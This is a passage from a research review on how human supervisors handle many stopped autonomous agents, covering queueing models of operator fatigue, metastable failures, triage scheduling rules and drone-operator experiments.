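For numerical illustrations, Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use a curve from an earlier experiment of theirs:

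S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds.

A request takes 99 seconds when x is 0, falls to a minimum of about 21 seconds near x = 0.58, and takes 61 seconds when x is 1. A supervisor who never gets a break eventually serves just under one request a minute.

Their remedy is a threshold policy, which releases the next request to the supervisor only when x is at or below a fixed value. With τ at 300 seconds, the best threshold for this curve is about 0.65. When requests are waiting, the supervisor spends 22 seconds on one, rests for 11, and starts the next. At that pace, the supervisor serves about 1.8 requests a minute, nearly twice as many as when working without a pause.

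Suppose one request arrives every 40 seconds and the supervisor has been keeping up comfortably. A supervisor who works without pausing recovers if four extra requests arrive together, but not if five do. With five, the supervisor gets no break, slows down, and after about seven minutes needs more than 40 seconds per request, so the backlog grows from then on. Under the threshold policy, the same five extra requests clear in about 12 minutes.

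Savla and Frazzoli proved that the threshold policy keeps the backlog bounded at every arrival rate up to a certain maximum, whatever the initial backlog and state of the supervisor. They also proved that no other way of timing the releases can do so at a higher rate. Under any schedule, a supervisor who serves n requests and finishes in the same state they started in needs at least n times the length of the best work-and-rest cycle. Requests that arrive faster than one per cycle must therefore pile up, and the threshold policy serves one request per cycle.

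The theorem guarantees only that the backlog stays bounded, which is weaker than guaranteeing a return to normal. At exactly the maximum rate, a backlog of 15 could stay at 15 forever without violating the theorem. Below the maximum rate, the backlog clears, so the policy also makes the fleet stable in the stronger sense. The 2009 proof assumes identical requests arriving at regular intervals. The later paper extends the results to random arrival times and shows that variation in task size raises the maximum rate.

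The policy never drops a request, so requests have to wait. Waiting does little harm to a queue of photographs to inspect, but more to hovering drones. The theorem also doesn't account for requests that multiply or get harder while they wait. If stopped cars block other cars, for example, more requests build up each time the supervisor rests. A supervisor with six drones in trouble may also refuse to sit idle for 11 seconds, even if doing so would help.

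### Pools with two stable states

Pooled supervision can also jam. *Service Systems with Slowdowns* (Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, 2015) modified Erlang-A, a standard call-centre model in which several people serve a shared queue and some callers hang up before anyone answers, so that service slowed as the system became congested. When service speed depended only weakly on load, the pool could still combine good service with high utilisation, though it needed different staffing from an ordinary call centre.

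When service speed depended strongly on load, the pool switched at random between a regime where staff were busy and callers got good service and one where the queue was long and service stayed poor. Dong and colleagues call this bistability. An unlucky run of requests can push such a pool into the bad regime without any outside trigger, and a lucky run can bring it back.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping the system out of the bad regime with an admission policy, which limits which requests may join the queue. Savla and Frazzoli's policy instead accepts every request and delays some. In a drone fleet, once the backlog passes a certain size, admission control could mean that a drone with a minor fault lands at the nearest safe site instead of asking for help, or that no new flights take off.

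Callers who hang up also help a call centre recover, because they shorten the queue. A robotaxi blocking a junction cannot leave the queue, so a jam in a robotaxi fleet would probably last longer than one in a call centre with the same slowdown. The order of service matters too. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) analyses a system with two classes of customer, one of which is always served first, and finds three states in which it can settle.

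### The same failure in computer systems

Software engineers call self-sustaining backlogs metastable failures. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) for a pattern they had seen over years of running large systems, in which a temporary trigger causes a failure that continues after the trigger is gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) concentrates on a common kind, the retry storm. A program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again, which is sensible when one message has been lost but harmful when the server is overloaded.

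Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. If a short outage leads every program to send each request twice, the server receives 120 a second and answers late, which causes more retries. The overload continues until demand, not counting retries, falls below 50 a second, even though the server handled 60 easily before the outage. Retries play the same role here as the supervisor's tiredness in the fluid example.

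*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes stable, vulnerable and metastable states. A vulnerable system is healthy, but a strong enough trigger can push it into a metastable failure. In the fluid example, a fleet is vulnerable whenever between 1.2 and 2 requests arrive per minute, but its daily statistics would not show this. Bronson and colleagues likewise say that such failures in computer systems are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

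*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces metastable failures to cycles among parts that are each stabilising on their own. Robotaxis are a plausible parallel. A car stops when it is unsure, the car behind it stops when its way is blocked, and a remote assistant checks each scene with care. Each precaution is prudent, but together they can fill a street with waiting cars.

The comparison has limits. A server can discard stale requests instantly and with little loss, which nobody can do with a hovering drone. Engineers can also overload a copy of a server as often as they like. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. Fleet operators could use the same method, but they would first need to know how fast their supervisors work when overloaded.

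### How much of this researchers have measured in people

Savla and Frazzoli's U-shaped curve is the most direct evidence here because it comes from people doing a supervisory task. But they call the experimental support "loose", and *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) describes its evidence from human operators as preliminary. The theorems hold for any curve that fits their assumptions, but the exact threshold, and the difference between four extra requests and five, depend on this curve and on τ.

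Like Rudolph and Repenning's model, this one draws on the Yerkes-Dodson law, according to which performance rises with arousal or stress up to a point and then falls. The law originated in experiments that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that critics question whether it replicates and consider it vague. They defend it for work that people must finish within minutes or hours, where they find the evidence more favourable. The work of a supervisor with several stopped agents fits that description fairly well, but Rudolph and Repenning's own results come from simulation.

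Call centres provide far more data, but the results conflict. *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*, by Yom-Tov, Dong and Feldman, describes a centre where service slowed as the queue grew. *The Productivity Spectrum*, by Ashkanani, analyses 58,460 calls that 23 people at a Kuwaiti hospital handled in one month, and finds that calls overall got shorter as workload rose. The findings are compatible if people speed up at first and slow down only when the pressure lasts. Shorter calls may also involve unnoticed mistakes that lead to further calls. Neither study covers workers who had to bring machines back under control.

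Evidence that delay makes later service longer comes mainly from hospitals, where patients can deteriorate while they wait. None of these models includes the corresponding figures for fleets, such as how many extra requests a stopped robotaxi causes per minute. Researchers have collected workload ratings from air traffic controllers, but these can't replace the missing figures, because a controller can feel overloaded while still resolving problems at the usual rate.

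Whether a fleet can jam depends on whether the supervisor's slowest sustained rate is above the routine rate of requests. If it is, and waiting agents cause few new requests, every backlog clears. In the fluid example, a fleet producing 1.1 requests a minute would be safe from jamming, but the supervisor would be busy only 55 percent of the time. An operator who doesn't know the slowest rate can't tell how much of that idle time is needed to prevent jamming.

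The models differ on what causes the slowdown. Savla and Frazzoli attribute it to recent work, while Rudolph and Repenning attribute it to the pressure of unresolved problems. Enforced breaks should help if recent work is the cause. If pressure is the cause, a break during which the backlog visibly grows could make things worse, and showing the supervisor one request at a time might be better. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving people the same sequence of tasks with the waiting queue either visible or hidden.

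## Which agent to help first: scheduling rules and how people choose

A supervisor with several stopped agents can limit the damage by helping them in a better order, without working faster. Triage means choosing that order and deciding which agents to leave or stop. The simplest rule is first come, first served, which requires no information about the agents. Shortest job first requires an estimate of how long it will take to help each agent. Under a third rule, the supervisor divides the damage done by each minute of waiting by the minutes of help required, and starts with the agent that has the highest ratio.

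A delay in helping can do far more harm with one agent than with another. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, compare an overturned ground robot with one that keeps exploring the same area because it can't get through a narrow gap. The overturned robot does nothing useful until someone rights it, which may take a lot of attention. The stuck robot still collects some information and may take much less attention to correct.

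### Four agents and one supervisor

Suppose four agents ask for help within a few seconds of each other, in the order D, A, B, C. Each agent's delay causes a loss that grows until the supervisor has finished helping it. The loss could be measured in money, minutes of passenger delay or anything else the operator wants to reduce.

| Agent | Minutes of help needed | Delay cost per minute | Cost divided by minutes |
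|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the supervisor helps them in order of arrival, D is back at work after 8 minutes, A after 9, B after 13 and C after 15. The total weighted downtime is 8 × 4 + 9 × 1 + 13 × 6 + 15 × 5 = 194.

| Rule | Order | Average time until an agent is back at work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | D, A, B, C | 11.25 minutes | 194 |
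| Shortest job first | A, C, B, D | 6.5 minutes | 118 |
| Highest ratio of cost to time | C, B, A, D | 7.5 minutes | 113 |

Most of the reduction comes from not starting with D, which takes a long time to help and is not especially urgent. Just moving D to the end and leaving the others in order of arrival lowers the total to 126.

The ratio rule, which operations researchers call Smith's rule, gives the lowest possible total here. To see why, take two agents, i and j, that the supervisor helps one after the other. Let s be the minutes of help each needs and c its delay cost per minute. Helping i first makes j wait an extra sᵢ minutes, which costs cⱼ × sᵢ. Helping j first costs cᵢ × sⱼ. So i should go first if

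cᵢ / sᵢ > cⱼ / sⱼ.

Any order that breaks the rule contains two neighbours that the supervisor could swap at a saving.

If delay causes the same loss for every agent, the ratio rule becomes shortest job first. If every agent needs the same amount of help, as six drones with an identical fault might, the supervisor should start with the agent whose delay causes the greatest loss.

Mau tested a related rule, designed to get robots working on their own again sooner, in a simulation of robots surveying an area. The robots covered ground much faster under this rule than under first come, first served. The rate of coverage is stronger evidence than Mau and Dolan's count of robots helped, because easy jobs can inflate that count.

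### Deadlines and blocked agents

The ratio rule assumes that the cost of delay rises steadily. Suppose instead that B is a drone with five minutes of battery left, and it will crash unless the supervisor finishes with it in that time. Under the ratio order, the supervisor finishes with B at 6 minutes, which is too late. The lowest-cost order that saves B is B, C, A, D, with a total cost of 121. The total is higher than 113 because C now waits four minutes longer.

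Suppose A is sitting on the only landing pad B can reach, so the supervisor has to deal with A before B. The order with the lowest total delay cost is then A, B, C, D, with a total of 126, and B lands just as its battery runs out. A has to go first even though its delay cost is the lowest of the four. If C were on the pad instead, B could not land there before the sixth minute under any order. The supervisor would then have to bring B down somewhere else at once, or accept its loss and spend the time on the others.

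An agent's delay cost can also rise when it blocks other agents. If A were a stopped car holding up three working cars, each losing 2 a minute, its delay cost would be 7 a minute instead of 1, and its ratio would be 7, well above C's. A supervisor who looks only at A's own state would miss this.

When agents depend on each other, one round of help may not be enough. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the operator has to make the other push to keep the box straight, and then the first needs attention again. For dependent robots like these, a list of priorities made at the start won't stay correct for long. Sycara and Lewis expect the effort of controlling independent robots to grow in proportion to their number, and the effort of controlling dependent ones to grow faster.

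### When the priorities are wrong

In a real fleet, software would probably have to estimate the times and costs, and some of its estimates would be wrong. Suppose it estimates that D will take one minute when D actually takes 8. D's apparent ratio is then 4, so the supervisor helps D first. The order becomes D, C, B, A, and the total cost is 181, almost as high as when the supervisor helps agents in order of arrival.

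Other errors do little harm. If the software estimates 4 minutes for C instead of 2, C and B swap places and the total rises from 113 to 121. If it rates the harm of delaying A ten times too high, A goes first, but the total rises only to 118 because A takes just a minute. The main risk is underestimating a long job, which is easy to do when the fault is new.

A time limit protects against this kind of error. If the supervisor leaves D after the promised minute, helps C, B and A, and then returns to D, the total is 125. Even if the supervisor has to start over on D, the total is only 129.

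In *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Model Multi-Robot Multi-Operator Teamwork*, Gao and Cummings describe an experiment that limited how long operators stayed with one robot. Pairs of operators searched for victims with 24 simulated robots, either taking 12 each or sharing them all. After 30 seconds, the software recommended that some operators move to another robot. Others got the same recommendation and were switched automatically five seconds later. Gao and Cummings' simulation of these teams came within one standard error of the experimental results in every condition. They don't report whether the limits improved the search.

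### Choosing for a whole fleet

Finding the best order gets much harder when agents can fail again or recover only with some probability. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) considers delivery robots that must each complete a series of tasks. A robot may get stuck at any task and stays stuck until an operator helps. Operators can also take over a robot that is still working, for instance before a difficult stretch. The aim is to minimise the expected penalty until all the robots reach their destinations, with later penalties counting slightly less.

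A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states in this model, so ten robots have 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, combinations of states. An exact solution has to account for all of them. Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, a limited resource has to be divided among several options, and the problem is "restless" if the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them.

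Their method gives each robot a number called a Whittle index. If the supervisor had to pay a fee for every minute spent helping, a robot's index would be the fee at which helping it in its current state and leaving it alone were equally good. With three operators available, the three robots with the highest indices get help. Each index depends only on that robot, so adding robots or operators doesn't require recalculating the existing indices. The method works only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile where a lower fee did not. This condition held in 999 of 1,000 random test cases when later costs counted for clearly less than immediate ones, and in 940 when they counted for almost as much.

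In 100 small simulated problems, with up to four robots and two operators, the index's penalty was at most 1.13 times the lowest possible. On larger problems, the index beat every other method tested. The worst method was helping any stuck robot, with random choice when there were more than the operators could help. For nine robots and three operators, the index took under two millionths of a second to compute, while a method that calculated two steps ahead took 62 seconds.

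The calculation assumes that the robots fail independently and that their failure rates are known. If radio interference stops six robots, the index can still rank them. But it will use the usual failure rates for the robots still moving, and it leaves out the harm a stopped robot does to those behind it.

An operator's own choices can replace the failure rates. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, recorded which of four robots a person chose to control, and trained software to make the same choice among twelve. The software gives each robot a score, φ, based on its state, and assumes that a person picks robot i with probability

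P(i) = e^φ(i) / Σ e^φ(j),

where the sum runs over all the robots. A robot that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be the one chosen.

This method treats every choice as a comparison between robots, which matters when several are in trouble at once. A simpler method would look at each robot separately and learn from whether the person stepped in. If two robots were in danger and the person could save only one, the simpler method would wrongly count the other as safe. In a simulated test with twelve robots, the comparison method matched the correct choice 79 percent of the time, and the simpler one 32 percent.

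Twelve people then guided twelve simulated robots through a video-game building. They did significantly better when the software switched them to a robot at regular intervals than when they chose for themselves. The effect was modest. Based on the published statistics, this assistance accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance not explained by the other factors in the analysis. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own success at 2.25 without assistance and 3.92 with it. After they had seen their scores, the ratings were 2.92 and 3.25, and the difference was no longer significant.

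Software that copies a person's priorities also copies that person's mistakes. Swamy and colleagues note that people may change their approach as the number of robots grows. If they do, choices made with four robots would poorly predict choices made with twelve. The recorded choices may also include no simultaneous failures, as with Crandall and colleagues' model.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study a pool of supervisors helping robots that all run the same control program, which keeps learning from the supervisors' actions. They aim to maximize return on human effort, which is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spend helping, adjusted for the number of people and robots. Their preferred rule normally puts stuck robots first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck.

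At first, however, the rule leaves stuck robots idle so that people can guide a few working ones, because the examples this provides improve the whole fleet. The four-agent calculation would never lead to this choice, since it doesn't include the benefit of preventing later failures.

In simulations with 100 robots, where trained programs stood in for ten human supervisors, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. With four real robot arms and two people supervising, it did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency partly explains the smaller advantage. A person may choose either of two equally good pushes, which makes the robot look uncertain even though it needs no help.

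The rule did less well in one simulated task, turning a cube in a robotic hand. It led to more resets by the supervisors than other rules did, probably because robots that got help quickly soon dropped the cube again. Giving priority to stopped agents can therefore waste time if nobody has fixed what stopped them. The model also assumes that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and can move between robots without delay.

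Newer work has not settled the supervisor's role in these systems. *HECTOR* (2026), a proposal for supervising robot fleets on continuing tasks, finds that many existing methods give operators little support for checking and changing a plan while it is running, and often leave them with static displays or plans they can review only afterwards. A supervisor would need that support during a common-cause failure, because the software's ranking may rest on assumptions that have just stopped being true.

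### How people choose under time pressure

Sheridan and Tulga, in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, represented triage as a simple computer game. Blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline and disappeared if they reached it. A player earned points by holding a cursor level with one block at a time until it shrank away, and taller blocks were worth more. A new block appeared in each of three rows about every 20 seconds.

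Three people played for 400 seconds under each set of conditions. They earned 93 percent of the available points in the standard game, 89 percent when the blocks moved two and a half times as fast, 80 percent when new blocks appeared a third more often, and 65 percent when each block took twice as long to remove. Their scores differed by at most about six percentage points in any condition, but three people are too few to show how much supervisors in general would differ.

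Sheridan and Tulga compared the players with a program that worked out the best sequence for all the blocks in view, took the first step, and recalculated whenever a new block appeared. The players' scores were close to the program's. Full planning was best when all the blocks were present from the start, but when new blocks kept appearing, the program sometimes did slightly better if it gave less weight to the later steps of its plan.

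Planning too far ahead can leave no time for new tasks. Suppose someone has just enough time to finish a minor task that is about to expire and then do an important one. If a second important task appears in the meantime, one of the important tasks will miss its deadline. Sheridan and Tulga therefore advise people with many short deadlines and frequent new tasks to do the most important task first and mostly ignore which deadline is closest.

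The right approach depends on whether the common cause is over. If a brief power cut has stopped six agents, the supervisor can plan the whole order, including which agent to help first to meet a deadline. If a storm is still spreading, more agents will probably fail, and a plan with no spare time that saves a minor agent may mean losing a major one.

Tulga and Sheridan (1980), in *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, found a reasonable fit between people's choices and a model of this type. People in the experiments also rated their workload higher as demand rose, but only while they could keep up. Beyond that point their ratings fell, as though they cared less as their performance got worse. Sheridan (1983) calls this result remarkable in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*. A low rating during a mass failure could therefore mean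 that the supervisor is coping or has given up.

Sheridan also reports a follow-up in which three people compared the workload of different versions of the game. Their judgements depended strongly on how often new tasks appeared, and not on how fast deadlines approached or how long each task took. If supervisors react the same way, several short problems in quick succession may feel worse than one long problem that takes the same total time.

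### Does it help to tell people where to look?

Alarms and automatic ranking are meant to save the supervisor from having to find the agent that needs help most. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this at the University of Pittsburgh in two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots (*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*). The participants, who had no experience controlling robots, mainly had to find victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. They also had to steer failed robots back to their routes.

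In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms. In another, a panel showed all the failed robots at once. In the third, the panel showed one failed robot at a time, in the order they failed, until the person had dealt with it. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should have made no difference.

When people could see every alarm at once, they took a total of 933 seconds to turn to failed robots, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. When they saw one alarm at a time, they took 1,120 seconds, which was not significantly faster than without alarms. They also took longer to select a robot that had a victim in view, with a total of 1,548 seconds compared with 1,303 when they could see every alarm. The number of victims found and the overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions.

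In the second experiment, another 30 people each supervised eight robots. The robots had four kinds of failure that took different amounts of time to fix, so shortest job first could have an advantage. The failures ranged from getting stuck to disappearing from the map, which took longest to fix. The panel showed all the alarms, only the one expected to take the least time to fix, or only the oldest. If people could follow directions without losing efficiency, shortest job first should have done best.

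| Average per session | All alarms shown | Shortest job only | Oldest alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Seconds from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 | 478 | 583 |

People did not fix more failures with shortest job first than with the full list of alarms, and they fixed 12 percent fewer when they saw only the oldest alarm than when they saw the full list. However, people who chose for themselves from the full list missed more victims and reported more frustration. The number of victims found was again about the same in every condition. The published statistics imply that the type of panel accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in failures fixed and 41 percent of the variation in victims missed, after allowing for individual differences.

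Sycara and Lewis take the second experiment as support for the idea that software can direct an operator's attention effectively, but Lewis and colleagues consider both experiments together and say that they do not confirm it. The results fit the narrower claim that a good order imposed by software is better than a poor one, but may be no better than letting people see all the alarms and choose.

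Swamy and colleagues' results seem more favourable to automatic choice, but they made a different comparison. Their participants had to watch twelve robots without an alarm panel, so the software helped them notice problems as well as rank them. In Pittsburgh, the full list already showed people which robots were in trouble. Swamy's software also followed each person's habits, which probably made its choices easier to accept. An earlier version only highlighted the recommended robot and left the choice to the user, but they found that this confused people, who preferred automatic switching.

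Neither study made many robots fail at the same moment. Participants in Pittsburgh fixed roughly one failure a minute, and this work was secondary to the search. Lewis and colleagues suggest that directed attention could be more useful under heavier load, because people under severe time pressure tend to rely on automation. That reliance would also make them less likely to question a wrong priority, such as one based on the mistaken one-minute estimate for D.

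### The cost of switching between agents

Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results. People may have ignored a direction that conflicted with their own plans. Or they may have lost time because they hadn't chosen the switch themselves and had to work out the new robot's situation from the start. A single alarm identified the robot to help but gave little information about it or the rest of the team, and people still had to find that robot among the camera pictures and on the map.

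Changing actions takes little time. *Strategic Task Management*, a review of research on sudden increases in workload, reports that people can stop even a complex action in 200 to 400 milliseconds and can move their attention between sources of information within a few tenths of a second. But those laboratory tasks were simple and rarely required people to return to something they had left unfinished. Supervisors have to do that whenever they leave one agent half-repaired to deal with a more urgent one.

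Some people fail to switch tasks at all. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet became so preoccupied with a landing-gear problem that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. *Strategic Task Management* uses the accident as an example of poor task management, but warns that accident reports seldom reveal why a crew set the wrong priorities. It also found little data on how well people's own sense of priority guides their actions in real operations.

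If the supervisor needs an extra minute to understand each agent before helping it, the cost of the order C, B, A, D in the four-agent calculation rises from 113 to 149. The extra minute doubles the time for A but adds only an eighth to the time for D, so short jobs lose some of their advantage. Once this switching time exceeds 80 seconds per agent, the supervisor should help D before A.

Grouping agents by fault can recover some of this time. Lewis and colleagues think that shortest job first may have helped people partly because it tended to put similar failures together. In the example of six hovering drones, each decision took 90 seconds. If diagnosing a fault that all six share takes 60 of those seconds, the supervisor needs 90 seconds for the first drone and 30 for each of the others. All six then take 4 minutes instead of 9, as long as no unrelated request interrupts and makes the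 supervisor start the diagnosis again.

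## Experiments with operators of several drones

An overloaded supervisor may stop looking at some agents for a while, which is a cruder form of triage than any scheduling rule. Cummings and Mitchell saw this happen in an experiment they describe in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They gave four simulated military drones to each of 12 people with experience of drones, flying or the armed forces. Each drone followed a planned route to a series of targets, and the participant had to make sure it fired within set time windows.

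Each participant completed two half-hour sessions. The easier one had 7 unexpected events and the harder one had 13, with groups of two or three arriving within a minute. An event could be a new target, a new danger area or a system failure that might force a drone to return to base.

Cummings and Mitchell also compared four levels of automated help, with three people at each level. At the lowest level, people read the schedule from a table. At the second, they saw the same information as a coloured timeline. The third level added software that highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at the same time and suggested how to ease the workload. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, and the person had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

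In the easier session, the level of help made no significant difference. In the harder session, performance generally fell, and the people who saw highlighted bottlenecks scored significantly worse than everyone else. Cummings and Mitchell trace this to a button for requesting more time at a target. Under pressure, these people used it to try to smooth out bottlenecks 10 or 15 minutes ahead, although predictions that far ahead were much less certain than those for the next five minutes. The requests added to their workload and took attention from more urgent tasks. Such feedback can make a backlog sustain itself, but with three people per level of help, the experiment is weak evidence for this.

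Participants fired on seven wrong targets in the harder session and one in the easier session. When questioned, people with the most automation showed the best understanding of what was happening, yet they made more of these errors than people at the two middle levels. The difference was not statistically significant, but Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these people let the software fire without checking its actions against new orders. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* cites drone research by Dixon, Wickens and Chang for the point that high levels of automation hurt performance particularly when the automation is unreliable. A faulty software update could make the automation unreliable on every drone at once.

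Participants became overloaded only in the harder session. Some then ignored one or more drones, while others kept trying to supervise all four. Cummings and Mitchell describe one trial of each kind. One person concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a danger area. The other tried to control all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. That person later sent two drones home, but too late to save the mission. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that concentrating on fewer drones for short periods works better. They report no statistical test of this, and the more successful person may have been more skilled.

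### Two aircraft in conflict at once

Monk and colleagues measured how a second simultaneous problem affects response times. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots each flew three 40-minute simulations at NASA, with one, three and five large drones. They had to send the drones to circle over a series of sites while a detect-and-avoid system warned them of nearby traffic. In each simulation, six other aircraft came into conflict with the pilot's drones. When pilots had three or five drones, two of these conflicts began at the same moment and involved different drones. The main display showed traffic warnings only for the drone the pilot had selected, so the pilot had to select the other drone before dealing with its conflict.

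| Average result | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond: one conflict, selected drone | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Seconds to respond: one conflict, another drone | – | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Seconds to respond: two conflicts, selected drone | – | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Seconds to respond: two conflicts, the other drone | – | 30.5 | 28.1 |
| Seconds off course after a conflict | 46 | 60 | 70 |
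| Seconds of unnecessary circling per site | 16 | 76 | 214 |
| Sites completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Going from three drones to five barely changed the response times, but a second conflict roughly doubled how long the unselected drone waited for a response. Pilots usually finished with the selected drone before turning to the other, and some did not notice the second conflict until its alert became more urgent. They still kept the required separation in all but 3 of 265 conflicts. One of those three failures was due to a slow response, and in the other two the pilot turned back towards the original route too soon.

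No pilot faced more than two conflicts at once. The second response came about 13 seconds after the first, so if each further conflict added the same delay, the fourth drone would wait about 55 seconds. The system's guidance for less urgent threats extends at most 55 seconds ahead, which would leave that drone almost no margin. Pilots might do better, since they answered the most urgent alerts in 10 seconds on average, but they might do worse if they lost track of which drones they had already dealt with.

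Routine work suffered much more than traffic avoidance. With five drones, each one circled for over three and a half minutes longer than necessary at each site, even though nothing was wrong with it. No alarm signaled that a drone had finished circling or that a conflict had passed. In the revised fan-out formula, this delay counts as waiting caused by lost situation awareness. Pilots also completed fewer sites per drone as the number of drones grew, about 3.1 with three drones and 2.5 with five.

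Pilots thought they could comfortably manage about three drones at most when each drone needed a person to start every leg of its journey. About 70 percent of the pilots would have accepted automatic avoidance for threats requiring immediate action, especially if they had another emergency to handle.

### A closure that diverts several drones

Closing a block of airspace can disrupt several drones at once, since every drone due to cross it needs a new route. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) closed airspace without warning during simulated package deliveries at NASA. They varied how many drones each closure affected and whether software helped with the new routes.

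With automated help, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload. Help did not significantly affect whether they avoided the closed airspace, because they nearly always did so by hand too. This is the most encouraging result on common causes in these experiments, but the task was mild. The drones still worked, the pilots knew what had happened, and they could solve the problem the same way for each drone.

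When high ground lay in the way of a new route, pilots often had to send several sets of instructions to the same drone, whereas one was usually enough for a simple sideways diversion. One closure can therefore create much more work for some drones than for others, which reduces the time a supervisor saves by treating them as a group.

Because of the pandemic, pilots worked from outside the laboratory and told a researcher which commands to enter, so the response times include a spoken exchange. Sadler and colleagues consider the method effective. It should have little effect on the comparison between manual and automated routing, but it makes the absolute times a poor guide to how many diversions one pilot could handle in a minute.

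### Why 76 drones did not overload Wing's pilots

Drones flown by the delivery company Wing choose their routes and respond to many unexpected events without human help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wing's pilots could supervise far more drones at once. The Oregon State University team used Wing's normal interface and its delivery simulator, set over the Dallas-Fort Worth area. Seven pilots took part, but the team excluded one because of incorrect simulator settings.

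Each pilot completed two one-hour trials on the same day. The first used either 10 or 24 "nests", the sites where drones take off and land, with about 30 drones in flight. The second always used 24 nests and many more drones. Each trial had six ten-minute blocks in a fixed order: normal flying, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, normal flying, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, normal flying, and bad weather.

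Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, muscle activity and speech, and software used these data to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues count 60 or more as overload. Pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions about the situation.

| | 10 nests | 24 nests | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
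| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The computer model had predicted overload throughout. Its standard version adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for drones that a pilot mostly just watches, and replaced it with

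w = a(1 + r ln n),

where w is the workload of watching n drones, a is the workload of watching one, and r sets how quickly it grows. They chose r = 0.5 partly from the work of ASSURE (2021), a research centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration whose study of multi-drone supervision used computer models of the tasks. With this value, going from 27 drones to 76 raises w by about 20 percent. The sensor estimate rose by less than one point.

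Encounters with crewed aircraft also had little effect. In the trial with more drones, one crewed aircraft raised the sensor estimate slightly but significantly, by about one and a half points. For two crewed aircraft in that trial, the model predicted a workload of 119, while the sensors estimated 27. The prediction was high because the model assumed that the pilot would handle each encounter separately. Pilots did look around more when the two aircraft were far apart, making 18 percent more eye fixations than in the block with one. But Adams and colleagues had designed the encounters so that pilots would only need to watch and would not have to stop any deliveries.

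Bad weather was the closest thing to a common cause in the trials, because it affected every drone in the area. The right response was to pause deliveries. This single action keeps new drones on the ground while those in the air finish their journeys and land by themselves, so no pilot had to rescue drones individually. Pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do so in practice, and the experiment left that command out.

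Even so, several pilots missed the change, which appeared as an updated line of weather code in a corner of the screen. In the first trials, four of the six pilots had not noticed or reacted a little over two minutes after the change, and three still had not after nearly six minutes. Seven of the eight wrong answers in those trials came from the weather block, which supplied only a sixth of the questions. Pilots did better in the second trial, when they knew what to expect. Adams and colleagues partly blame the initial briefings, which did not tell every pilot when to expect a weather update.

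A low workload reading can therefore also mean that the pilot has not noticed a problem. The overall accuracy score hides this too, because in the other blocks the right answer to two of the three questions was nearly always that nothing would change.

Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. The trial with the most drones always came second, so practice could have offset some of the effect of the added workload. Several pilots said that their first trial felt harder because they did not know what was coming. With only six pilots, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

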